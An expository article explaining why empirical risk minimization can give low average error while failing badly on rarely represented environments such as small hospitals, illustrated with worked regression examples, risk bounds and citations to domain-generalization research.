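# Why Empirical Risk Minimization Can Fail on Rare Environments

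## Environments, average risk and the mixing distribution

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard principle for training a predictor from examples. A researcher collects inputs with their correct answers, or labels, such as X-rays with diagnoses. The researcher then chooses a family of candidate predictors, such as all neural networks of one design, and searches it for the one with the lowest average error on the collected examples. The principle has a strong mathematical justification when future cases arise in the same way as the training examples. In practice, the examples often come from several hospitals, countries or groups of users in very unequal amounts, and a predictor with a low average error can still fail badly on a source that supplied little of the data.

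The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. For yes-or-no questions, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. An environment, also called a "domain" or "group" in some papers, is a condition under which people collect data, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The risk $R_e(f)$ is the expected loss of predictor $f$ on data from environment $e$.

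The best-known illustration of the problem is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a similar failure in a real recognition system, which identifies a cow in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence but leaves "cow" out of its top labels for cows on a beach.

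When the pictures come from two countries, each country is an environment. If 80 percent of the cows are on grass in the first country and 90 percent in the second, the rule "green means cow" gets 20 percent of the cows wrong in the first and 10 percent in the second. It gets nearly all of them wrong on a stretch of coast where cows live on sand. The background is a spurious feature, an input feature whose relation to the label changes from one environment to another.

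### Average risk, worst-case risk and regret

The mixing distribution $w(e)$ is the share of the training data that comes from each environment. In practice, these shares can be uneven. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) combined 311,400 intensive-care stays from four databases. One American database, eICU, supplied 59 percent of them, a second American one 24 percent, a Swiss one 10 percent and a Dutch one under 7 percent. What counts as one environment is partly a choice, because eICU contains records from 208 hospitals and each could be treated as a separate environment.

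Average risk, $\sum_e w(e) R_e(f)$, is the sum of the environments' risks, each multiplied by that environment's share. Worst-case risk is the largest $R_e(f)$ over a stated set of environments. Regret is the risk in an environment minus the lowest risk that any available predictor attains there. The following invented numbers for a single predictor in three hospitals show how much these measures can differ.

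| Hospital | Share of data | Error rate | Contribution to average | Lowest attainable error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4% | 3.6 points | 3% | 1 point |
| B | 9% | 10% | 0.9 points | 9% | 1 point |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points | 5% | 35 points |

The average risk is 4.9 percent and the worst-case risk is 40 percent. Hospital C, where the predictor is nearly useless, adds less to the average than hospital B does.

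The table includes regret because error can be high even when a predictor is close to the best available. Hospital B has more than twice the error of hospital A, but its patients are harder to diagnose, and no available predictor would do much better. Arjovsky raises this as a difficulty for worst-case risk in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019). A very noisy environment can determine the maximum, so two predictors that tie there have the same worst-case risk even if they differ elsewhere. A related quantity, excess risk, subtracts only the noise that no predictor could remove. It equals regret when the family of predictors contains the ideal one.

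The reverse also happens: a model can have a respectable score and a large regret. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU and measured it by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The model appeared to transfer well, scoring 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on the second American database, but a model trained on that second database scored 0.824 there.

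### What the classical guarantee covers

Vapnik's 1991 conference paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives the classical statement of ERM, building on work from the previous two decades. Vapnik assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution, and that labels follow a fixed, unknown conditional distribution. Computing the true risk $R(f)$ requires knowing these distributions, so ERM instead minimizes the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$, the average loss on $n$ training examples.

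For one predictor fixed in advance, the law of large numbers makes $\hat R(f)$ approach $R(f)$. That is too weak here, because the search favours whichever predictor got lucky on the training set. The guarantee needs uniform convergence: the gap between empirical and true risk must shrink for all members of the family at once. Suppose every gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Write $\hat f$ for the predictor that ERM picks and $f^*$ for the best one in the family. Then

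$$R(\hat f) \le \hat R(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le \hat R(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon .$$

The middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest empirical risk in the family. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and the risk of $\hat f$ approaches the lowest risk in the family. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for this.

How fast it happens depends on how flexible the family is. For yes-or-no prediction the measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that members of the family can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every $f$ in the family satisfies

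$$R(f) < \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1) - \ln \eta}{n}} .$$

Linear rules on ten input variables have $h = 11$. With 100,000 examples and $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.035, so the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about 3.5 percentage points. The bound holds for any distribution, provided the training and test examples both come from it.

Pooling the records of all three hospitals supplies a single distribution. A record drawn at random from the pooled file comes from hospital $e$ with probability $w(e)$, and within that hospital it follows the distribution $P_e$. The file is therefore a sample from the mixture $\sum_e w(e) P_e$. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, writes the training distribution in the same way. Because expectations add, the risk of $f$ on the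 mixture is $\sum_e w(e) R_e(f)$, the average risk. Vapnik's assumptions hold for the mixture, so the theorem applies. It bounds the average risk, 4.9 percent in the table, but gives no separate bound on the 40 percent.

Pooling also discards information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This similarity fits the theorem's assumption, but nobody can tell from the shuffled data which regularities hold for every writer.

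### Two averages under one name

The literature uses "ERM" for two different objectives. Pooled ERM ignores which environment an example came from, so each environment counts in proportion to its number of examples $n_e$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_e \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell(f(x_i^e), y_i^e) = \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\,\hat R_e(f).$$

The other objective averages the loss within each of the $N$ environments and then weights the environments equally, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_e \hat R_e(f)$. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes ERM as minimizing the sum of errors across domains and examples, which is the pooled version. Arjovsky writes ERM as an unweighted sum of environment risks. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes ERM both ways within a page, first as merging all the data and then as weighting each environment's risk by $1/N$.

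The two averages agree when all environments supply equally many examples, but can differ considerably otherwise. In the table, equal weighting raises the average from 4.9 percent to 18 percent. On the intensive-care data, it would raise the Dutch share of the weight from under 7 percent to 25 percent, and an error on a Dutch patient would count almost nine times as much as an error on an eICU patient. Claims that ERM neglects small environments refer to the pooled version. Equal weighting is one remedy, as is group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk among known groups.

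### Lists and continuous families

Hospitals form a finite list, but other environments vary continuously, for example in the brightness of a street scene or the friction of a simulated floor. The mixing distribution is then a density $p(e)$, and average risk is the integral $\int R_e(f)\,p(e)\,de$. No single value of $e$ has positive probability, so a rare environment is a range of values where the density is low.

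Arjovsky gives a simple example. The input $x_1$ is standard normal, the label is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and a second input is $x_2 = \beta y + \text{noise}$, where both noise terms have variance 1. Each real number $\beta$ is an environment. At $\beta = 1$ the best predictor is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Its expected squared error in environment $\beta$ is $(\beta^2 - 3\beta + 3)/2$, which is 0.5 at $\beta = 1$, 3.5 at $\beta = -1$ and 66.5 at $\beta = -10$. The predictor $x_1$ has risk 1 in every environment. If $\beta$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has an average risk of 0.625, which is lower than the risk of $x_1$, although its worst-case risk over all real $\beta$ is infinite.

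An infinite maximum risk over values that may never occur is a poor reason to reject a predictor, so a worst-case claim is only as meaningful as the set of environments it covers. Average risk is also hard to use in practice. Arjovsky points out that people who know roughly which environments are likely can seldom express that knowledge as a density, and even when they can, the integral is often intractable.

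### How environments differ

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the label's dependence on the input stays the same. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, gives the example of a disease classifier trained on volunteers in a clinical study and then used on the general public. The two populations differ, but a person with given measurements presumably has the same chance of having the disease in either.

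Posterior drift is a change in the probability of the label given the input, which also changes the best predictor. In Arjovsky's example, the best prediction is $(x_1+x_2)/2$ when $\beta = 1$ and $(x_1-x_2)/2$ when $\beta=-1$, so a large $x_2$ suggests a large $y$ in the first environment and a small $y$ in the second. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) uses the term in this broad sense. Scott reserves it for a milder case, in which the input distribution stays the same and the label probabilities change but still rank the inputs in the same order. For example, if one patient is more likely to be sick than another by one hospital's probabilities, the same is true by the other hospital's. Scott then combines this ordering condition with covariate shift, as does *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025).

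A difference in base rates is enough to produce drift in the broad sense. In the intensive-care data, 5.5 percent of the eligible eICU patients died, compared with 15.8 percent of the Dutch patients. If a clinical sign were ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, in both places, then by Bayes' rule a patient with the sign would have a 37 percent chance of dying at the eICU rate and a 65 percent chance at the Dutch rate. The best yes-or-no prediction for that patient would be survival in the eICU data and death in the Dutch data, even though the sign has the same likelihood ratio in both.

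The mixing distribution can also change while every environment and each $R_e(f)$ stay the same. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. One model in their collection identifies land use from satellite images with 55.3 percent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on where its users are. Koh and colleagues contrast subpopulation shift with domain generalization, in which the test environments are absent from training, but they concede that the distinction is less clear when a test environment appears very rarely in training.

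The cows and camels are an example of covariate shift, because the label given the whole photograph is the same in every country. A cow on sand is still a cow, so a single predictor can classify both countries' cows correctly. Drift appears only if the predictor uses only the background. Arjovsky notes that with unlimited data from even one sufficiently varied environment, minimizing risk would favour the animal's shape, which predicts the label perfectly, over the background, which does not. The network's mistake comes from limited data and from having more parameters than examples.

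### Environments as random draws

Vapnik's theory has a single distribution and no environments. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2021), Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues trace the next step to Jonathan Baxter, who in 2000 proposed a probability distribution over whole learning tasks. Most later work follows the version in Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2011 paper, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They applied it to flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. An expert must pick out the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is treated as an environment.

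The 2011 formulation has two stages. A meta-distribution $\mu$ independently generates environments (here, patients) for both training and testing, and each environment then generates its own examples (cells). The goal is a low expected loss on a new cell from a new patient, averaged over $\mu$. The predictor may use the new patient's unlabelled cells to adapt before classifying them. In a trial with ten training patients and 25 test patients, this adaptive method misclassified 2.29 percent of test cells, and a single classifier trained on the pooled data misclassified 2.32 percent. The gap is so small, and the patients so few, that the trial gives little reason to abandon pooling for that task.

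The meta-distribution differs from the mixing distribution of a dataset. Hospital C may supply 1 percent of the records because it is small or joined the project late, and still be as typical a draw from $\mu$ as hospital A. Blanchard and colleagues define risk as the expected average loss on a newly drawn dataset. They estimate it by averaging the loss within each training environment, then weighting the environments equally, whatever their sizes. The number of environments also becomes a sample size. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the expected risk in a new environment by the average training loss plus several error terms. Some of those terms shrink as the total number of examples grows, but others shrink only with the number of environments, so a million more records from the same three hospitals would not reduce them.

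## Why a low average can hide a disastrous rare environment

In the table of three hospitals, an average error of 4.9 percent goes together with an error of 40 percent in hospital C. More data in the same proportions need not help, because minimizing the average can favour exactly such a predictor. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Training minimizes average risk, with each environment $e$ weighted by its share $w(e)$ of the data.
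2. No available predictor is best in every environment.
3. The environments where the chosen predictor does badly have little weight under $w$.
4. What matters in use is something other than the same $w$-average.

The first premise is the definition of pooled ERM, which *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) writes as minimizing $\sum_e n_e R_e(f)$. The second premise, that environments conflict, is an assumption for now. How often real environments conflict is a separate question.

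When environments conflict, training has to trade risk in one against risk in another, and it weights each by its share of the data. Suppose common environments have total weight $1-p$ and rare ones have total weight $p$. A change that lowers the common risk by one unit still lowers the average if it raises the rare risk by less than $(1-p)/p$ units. At $p = 0.01$, that is 99 units. The resulting failure adds little to the average, so the usual check, the average loss on held-out records from the same pool, looks good. A predictor can therefore minimize the training objective and pass this check, yet be unfit for a use where something other than that average matters.

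The size of the failure depends on the problem and does not follow from the premises. Premise 3 assumes that the predictor does badly somewhere, and the first two premises explain why training does not correct it.

### A regression with two kinds of environment

Let the label depend on two inputs,

$$Y = X_1 + \eta X_2 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables and the noise is independent of both. The coefficient $\eta$ is 1 in the common environments and $-4$ in the rare ones. This is a two-valued version of an illustration by Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*.

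Take a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ and measure its squared error. Apart from the noise, it misses the label by $(1-a)X_1 + (\eta-b)X_2$. The inputs are independent with variance 1, so its excess risk in an environment is

$$(1-a)^2 + (\eta-b)^2 .$$

Setting $a = 1$ is best everywhere. The best $b$ is 1 in the common environments and $-4$ in the rare ones, which is the conflict that premise 2 requires. Pooled ERM with unlimited data minimizes

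$$(1-p)(1-b)^2 + p(-4-b)^2,$$

and the minimum is at the average coefficient, $b = (1-p) - 4p = 1-5p$. The excess risk is then $25p^2$ in the common environments and $25(1-p)^2$ in the rare ones. Weighting these by $1-p$ and $p$ gives an average of $25p(1-p)$.

| Weight of rare environments, $p$ | Coefficient of $X_2$ | Average excess risk | Excess risk, common | Excess risk, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
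| 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.06 | 22.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 24.5 |

From the first row to the last, the average falls steadily to a sixteenth of its initial value, but the rare environments get about 50 percent worse, which someone watching only the average would not see.

An excess risk of 24.5 is worse than the result of always predicting zero. In the rare environments, the predictable part of the label, $X_1 - 4X_2$, has variance 17, so always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 17. The pooled predictor does worse than that in the last two rows because its prediction rises with $X_2$, while the label in those environments tends to fall steeply as $X_2$ rises.

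Neither more data nor a more flexible model would change these numbers. The calculation already uses exact expectations, and the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ don't indicate which kind of environment a case comes from. The best prediction under squared error is the average label given the inputs, which in the pool is $X_1 + (1-5p)X_2$, so a neural network with unlimited data would learn the same formula.

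If the rare environments had no weight at all, the coefficient would be 1 and their excess risk would be 25. A share of 1 percent therefore improves their position very little compared with being absent from training. The figure of 25 is also a ceiling, for a reason that holds well beyond this example. Write $R_c$ and $R_r$ for the common and rare risks, $f$ for the predictor that minimizes the average, and $g$ for the one that is best in the common environments alone. Since $f$ minimizes the average,

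$$(1-p)R_c(f) + pR_r(f) \le (1-p)R_c(g) + pR_r(g).$$

But $R_c(g) \le R_c(f)$, so the inequality can hold only if $R_r(f) \le R_r(g)$. With unlimited data, training on the pooled environments therefore never gives a higher risk on the rare ones than training without them.

An environment with a small weight can still have a large influence. If the rare coefficient changes from $-4$ to $-400$ while $p$ stays at 0.01, the pooled coefficient becomes $-3.01$, the excess risk in the common environments rises to 16, and the average rises to about 1,590. One percent of the data has made predictions worse in every environment, and the average is no longer low. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that a small amount of probability on an extreme coefficient can move the pooled estimate drastically. Premise 3 is therefore about the product $w(e)R_e(f)$, rather than the weight alone. A small weight is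 enough to keep that product small for an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, but not always for squared error, which has no upper limit.

### How much failure a given average allows

Write $A$ for the average risk. If the loss is never negative, every term in $\sum_e w(e)R_e(f)$ is at least zero, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence

$$R_e(f) \le \frac{A}{w(e)} .$$

The same bound holds for excess risk, which is also never negative. In the regression, the bound for the rare environments is $25p(1-p)/p = 25(1-p)$, and their actual excess risk is $25(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.01$ these are 24.75 and 24.5, so a bound that uses only the average and the weight could hardly be tighter.

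For error rates, the bound is informative only for environments whose share of the data is larger than the average error. The average error in the hospital table is 4.9 percent, so the error can be at most 5.4 percent in hospital A and 54 percent in hospital B. For hospital C the formula gives 490 percent, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. A predictor with this average could be wrong about every patient in a hospital that supplied less than 4.9 percent of the records.

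Measured gaps can be much smaller than the bound permits. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a network by ERM on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from intensive care, and compared its accuracy across combinations of race and gender. Accuracy was 80.0 percent on average and 72.1 percent in the worst group, although an average error of 20 percent is compatible with complete failure in any group that makes up less than a fifth of the patients. The gap was smaller on GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, where accuracy was 95.1 percent on average and 93.3 percent in the worst group.

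Even so, much of the MIMIC-IV gap was avoidable. Gourabathina and colleagues added a small correction to the trained network, fitted mainly to examples where it had assigned the true label a low probability. This raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points, so the difficulty of classifying patients in that group did not fully explain the gap.

A similar bound covers a change in the mix. Suppose environments occur in use with probabilities $q(e)$ instead of $w(e)$. Then

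$$\sum_e q(e)R_e(f) = \sum_e \frac{q(e)}{w(e)}\,w(e)R_e(f) \le \max_e \frac{q(e)}{w(e)} \cdot A .$$

If the rare environments in the regression grow from 1 percent to 10 percent, the largest ratio is 10. The bound on the average excess risk is then 2.48, and the actual value is 2.45. When $q$ puts all its weight on one environment $e$, the bound reduces to $A/w(e)$.

*Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) gives a two-sided bound for covariate shift. If the ratio of the input densities in use and in training stays between two constants, the ratio of the expected losses lies between the same constants. Both densities integrate to 1, so the upper constant is never below 1 and the bound can never guarantee a lower risk in use than in training.

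The largest ratio is a crude measure when only one small environment has grown. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, replace it with a family of averages of the ratio, indexed by a number $\alpha > 1$. They prove their bound for changes in the input distribution, but the same algebra works for changes in the mix of environments. If the loss never exceeds $M$, the case $\alpha = 2$ is

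$$\sum_e q(e)R_e(f) \le \sqrt{M A \sum_e \frac{q(e)^2}{w(e)}} .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, the general formula becomes the largest-ratio bound. Suppose the shares of the three hospitals change from 90, 9 and 1 percent to 60, 30 and 10 percent. The largest ratio of new to old share is 10, so the new average error is at most 49 percent. The sum under the square root is 2.4, which lowers the bound to 34 percent. The actual new average error is 9.4 percent.

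Mansour and colleagues show that their bound is nearly tight when the new distribution can be anything. Their construction multiplies the probability of exactly the cases the predictor gets wrong. With the same value of 2.4, it turns an error rate of 4.9 percent into one of 26 percent. Changing the hospitals' shares raises the error less because it adds weight to whole hospitals, including the many patients the predictor classifies correctly.

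### Using the spread of risk across environments

Knowing how much the risk varies gives a sharper bound. Li and colleagues consider an environment drawn at random from the meta-distribution and show that, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

$$R_e(f) \le A + \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,V},$$

where $A$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the risk across environments. This is Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a proof that takes one line. Let $Z$ be the risk minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, and let $v$ be positive. Whenever $Z \ge v$, the quantity $(1+vZ)/(1+v^2)$ is at least 1, and so is its square. Therefore

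$$P(Z \ge v) \le E\left(\frac{1+vZ}{1+v^2}\right)^2 = \frac{1+v^2}{(1+v^2)^2} = \frac{1}{1+v^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to $\kappa$ gives $v = \sqrt{(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$, which is the factor in the bound.

The proof also identifies the worst case. The two sides are equal only if the square is exactly 1 when $Z \ge v$ and exactly 0 otherwise, so $Z$ can take only the values $v$ and $-1/v$. In other words, there must be two types of environment, as in the regression. There the two excess risks differ by $25(1-2p)$, so for $p$ below one half their standard deviation is $25(1-2p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $\kappa = p$, the bound becomes

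$$25p(1-p) + 25(1-p)(1-2p) = 25(1-p)^2 ,$$

which is exactly the excess risk of the rare environments. At $p = 0.01$, the mean contributes 0.25 of the total and the spread contributes the other 24.25.

The hospital table has three types of environment, so the bound is no longer exact. The standard deviation of the error rate is 3.9 points, and with $\kappa = 0.01$ the bound is 43.9 percent, close to Hospital C's actual error of 40 percent. The bound that used only the average and the weight put no limit on this error.

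The drawback is that the average does not reveal the variance. Li and colleagues warn that a small variance over the training environments does not guarantee a small variance over the meta-distribution. An error rate with mean $A$ can have a variance as large as $A(1-A)$. Substituting this value for $V$ gives a bound below 100 percent only when $\kappa$ is larger than $A$, the same limit as before. If every environment has the same risk, the variance is zero and the average is also the worst case, but relying on this requires first showing that the risks are equal.

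Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a strategy that works well for the average should also work for the worst case, because their worst-case bound rises and falls with their average-case bound. But the risks themselves can move in opposite directions. In the regression with $p = 0.01$, the coefficient $b = -1.5$ gives an excess risk of 6.25 in both kinds of environment. Moving $b$ to the pooled value of 0.95 cuts the average excess risk to 0.25 but raises the worst case to 24.5.

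### If training does not minimize the average

Training would choose that coefficient of $-1.5$ if it weighted the two kinds of environment equally, regardless of how many examples each has. The same coefficient minimizes the larger of the two excess risks. The argument therefore fails without premise 1, because rarity no longer determines which environments the model does badly on.

The conflict remains, however, and it now raises the common environments' excess risk from 0.0025 to 6.25. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the predictor is for.

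If pooled ERM exactly minimizes the true average risk, no other predictor can be at least as good in every environment and strictly better in one with positive weight, because that predictor would have a lower average risk. A network trained on a limited sample can fall short of this minimum, so in practice it may be possible to improve results for some groups without making any other group worse off.

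### If the failures are not rare

When severe failures are common, they raise the average enough to be noticed. With $p = 0.5$, the average excess risk in the regression is 6.25, the same as in each kind of environment.

ERM can pick a classifier that has moderate failures in many environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives an example with two classifiers for a yes-or-no question. One has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment. The other has an error rate of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 0.25 rather than 0.3, although it is no better than tossing a coin in half of the environments.

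Rarity is therefore not necessary for failure, but it reduces how much the failure adds to the average error. If the second classifier failed in a share $p$ of the environments, its average error would be $0.5p$, and ERM would prefer it for any $p$ below 60 percent. At 50 percent, the average error of 0.25 might prompt someone to look more closely, but at 1 percent it is only 0.005, and the classifier looks excellent.

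Dwork and colleagues judge a predictor by the proportion of environments in which its error exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The average error $A$ limits this proportion only loosely. Each such environment adds more than $\tau$ times its weight to the average, so their total weight is at most $A/\tau$. With a threshold of 0.3, an average of 0.25 allows up to 83 percent of environments to fail, and an average of 0.003 allows up to 1 percent. An average very close to zero therefore gives some protection, but not to an environment whose weight is below $A/\tau$.

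The original illustration by Meinshausen and Bühlmann also contains no rare environments. In their version, $\eta$ is spread evenly between $-4$ and 6. Its mean is 1, so the pooled predictor is $X_1 + X_2$. They judge it by explained variance, the amount by which a predictor reduces the expected squared error compared with always predicting zero. The predictable part of the label has variance $1+\eta^2$ and the predictor's excess risk is $(\eta-1)^2$, so the explained variance is

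$$(1+\eta^2) - (\eta-1)^2 = 2\eta .$$

The explained variance runs from $-8$ to 12 across environments, with an average of 2. It is negative in the 40 percent of environments where $\eta$ is negative. Using $X_1$ alone, as the maximin estimator does here, explains a variance of 1 in every environment.

Excess risk alone also doesn't show whether the pooled predictor helps or harms. It is 25 at both ends of the range. At $\eta = 6$ the predictions are too small in magnitude, but they still explain 12 of the 37 units of explainable variance, so people there are better off with the predictor than without it. At $\eta = -4$, predicting zero would give 17 units of error, and the pooled predictor adds 8 more.

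### If the average is what matters

If the mix of environments in use is the same as in training, and average loss is a fair measure of harm, premise 4 does not hold and no objection to the pooled predictor remains. At $p = 0.01$, its average excess risk is 0.25, compared with 1.15 for the predictor that ignores $X_2$ and 6.25 for the one with equal risks. Under these assumptions, the lower average justifies its poor results in the rare environments.

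Arjovsky concedes that ERM is essentially the best method available if training and test environments come independently from the same meta-distribution, only the average matters, and nothing else is known, but has reservations about the last condition. In the earlier example with an input $x_2 = \beta y + \text{noise}$, all the environments share one mechanism and differ only in $\beta$. Someone who knew that could do better than a method that assumes nothing.

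A small change in the mix does not overturn the choice either. In the regression trained on data with 1 percent rare cases, ignoring $X_2$ is better only when the rare environments make up more than 10.5 percent of cases in deployment, and the predictor with equal risks is better only above 25.5 percent. Anyone who objects to pooling because the mix may change therefore needs a rough estimate of how large the change will be.

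Premise 4 can also hold without any change. Patients in hospital C gain nothing from accurate diagnoses in hospital A, and a regulator may require each hospital to meet a minimum standard. Whether gains in one place may offset losses in another is an ethical or legal question, so we cannot settle it by calculating average risk.

The mix often changes over time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested this on ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures. They used the returns on all twelve over the previous five minutes, 60 numbers in all, to predict the return on the euro–dollar exchange rate over the next minute. They fitted a linear model by least squares to two-thirds of the data, more than half a million observations. The model did very well at the beginning of the training period, but its performance then declined, and it did much worse on the test data.

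Ordinary sampling error is an unlikely explanation, given so many observations for 60 coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann attribute the result to shifts in the underlying distribution, with the early period having too much influence on the fit. They also split the training data into three equal consecutive blocks and fitted a model that maximized the explained variance in the worst block. That model performed more evenly over time, and about as well on the test data as on the training data. The example uses one series and one split, and the choice of blocks was arbitrary. None of the blocks was rare, so the example is better evidence that pooling can favour one period over others than that it neglects small ones.

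The predictor can also change the mix of environments. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) analyses a service that retrains on its current users each round, assuming that people are more likely to leave when their expected loss is high. A group that the first model serves badly shrinks, so it has less weight in the next round. Under ERM, a model that starts out fair can become unfair in this way. The average over current users is a poor measure of the damage because it leaves out everyone who has left. In the regression, if the rare users' share falls from 5 percent to 1 percent between two rounds, the average excess risk drops from 1.19 to 0.25, but the excess risk for the remaining rare users rises from 22.6 to 24.5, giving them more reason to leave too.

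## When environments conflict and when one predictor suits them all

The argument depends most on the second of its four premises, that no available predictor is best in every environment. If one predictor is best in all of them, pooled ERM with unlimited data finds it or an equally good one, so predictions for an environment are no worse when it supplies only a small share of the data.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $R_e^*$ be the lowest risk that any predictor in the family attains in environment $e$, and suppose that a single predictor $g$ attains all of these minima. Let $f$ minimize the average risk. Then

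$$\sum_e w(e)R_e(f) \le \sum_e w(e)R_e(g) = \sum_e w(e)R_e^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_e w(e)\,[R_e(f)-R_e^*] \le 0 .$$

Each bracket is the regret of $f$ in one environment, and regret is never negative. The sum is at most zero only if every term is zero. Therefore $f$ has no regret in any environment where $w(e)$ is positive, however small.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for squared error. It assumes that the expected label given the input is the same in every environment, that each environment's inputs cover the whole input space, and that the family contains the function that gives this expected label. Under these assumptions, ERM converges to that function.

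The result also requires exact minimization. If training stops when the average risk is still $\delta$ above its minimum, the same argument only limits the regret to $\delta/w(e)$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a weight of 1 percent, that allows a regret of 10 percentage points. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) study a learner that stops at a fixed error rate and may return any classifier with that rate. One labelling rule is correct everywhere, so the environments don't conflict, yet all the errors could fall where training data are sparse. Their analysis deliberately ignores that real training methods reach some solutions more often than others, so it describes what could happen rather than what usually does.

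Whether environments conflict also depends on the loss. Suppose a clinical sign means a 70 percent chance of disease in one hospital and a 90 percent chance in another. The best yes-or-no answer is "disease" in both, so the hospitals don't conflict if the loss counts errors. But a model that forecasts probabilities should output 0.7 in the first hospital and 0.9 in the second, and it can't do both without knowing which hospital the patient is in.

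### One input, two right answers

Posterior drift causes a conflict when the same input calls for different predictions in different environments and the predictor does not receive the environment as an input. Arjovsky and colleagues devised a set of coloured digits, which Ahuja and colleagues extended, that makes the conflict easy to calculate. The label records whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, but a random 25 percent of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label with 75 percent accuracy. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label 90 percent of the time in the first environment, 80 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third.

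Ahuja and colleagues keep the third environment for testing. Suppose instead that it supplies a share $p$ of the training pool and the other two split the rest equally. When shape and colour disagree, the best pooled classifier follows whichever is wrong less often. Shape is wrong 25 percent of the time, and colour is wrong in a share $0.15(1-p) + 0.9p$ of the pool. If $p$ is below about 13 percent, colour is wrong less often, so the classifier ignores shape and has error rates of 10, 20 and 90 percent in the three environments. A classifier built for the third environment would predict the opposite of what colour indicates and have an error rate of 10 percent there.

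Ahuja and colleagues also built a version with covariate shift, in which the labels have no noise and colour correlates with them only because of how the digits were selected. Shape determines the label in every environment, so one classifier works in all of them.

### A family too small for every environment

Environments can conflict even when the label follows the same rule everywhere, if the family of predictors doesn't contain that rule. Let $y = x^2$, with no noise, and let the family contain only straight lines. In the common environment, $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the rare one, which has a weight of 1 percent, $x$ is always 3. The line $y = x$ is perfect in the common environment and any line through the point $(3, 9)$ is perfect in the rare one, but no line is perfect in both.

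Least squares on the pool gives roughly $y = -0.19 + 1.48x$, which predicts 4.25 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. The squared error is 0.06 in the common environment and 22.6 in the rare one. If the family also contained parabolas, both errors would be zero at any positive weight.

A model family is well-specified if it contains the true rule and misspecified if it does not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood, which ignores the shift, achieves the best possible rate of error on the new inputs when the model is well-specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that the same method can end up far from the best model for those inputs under misspecification.

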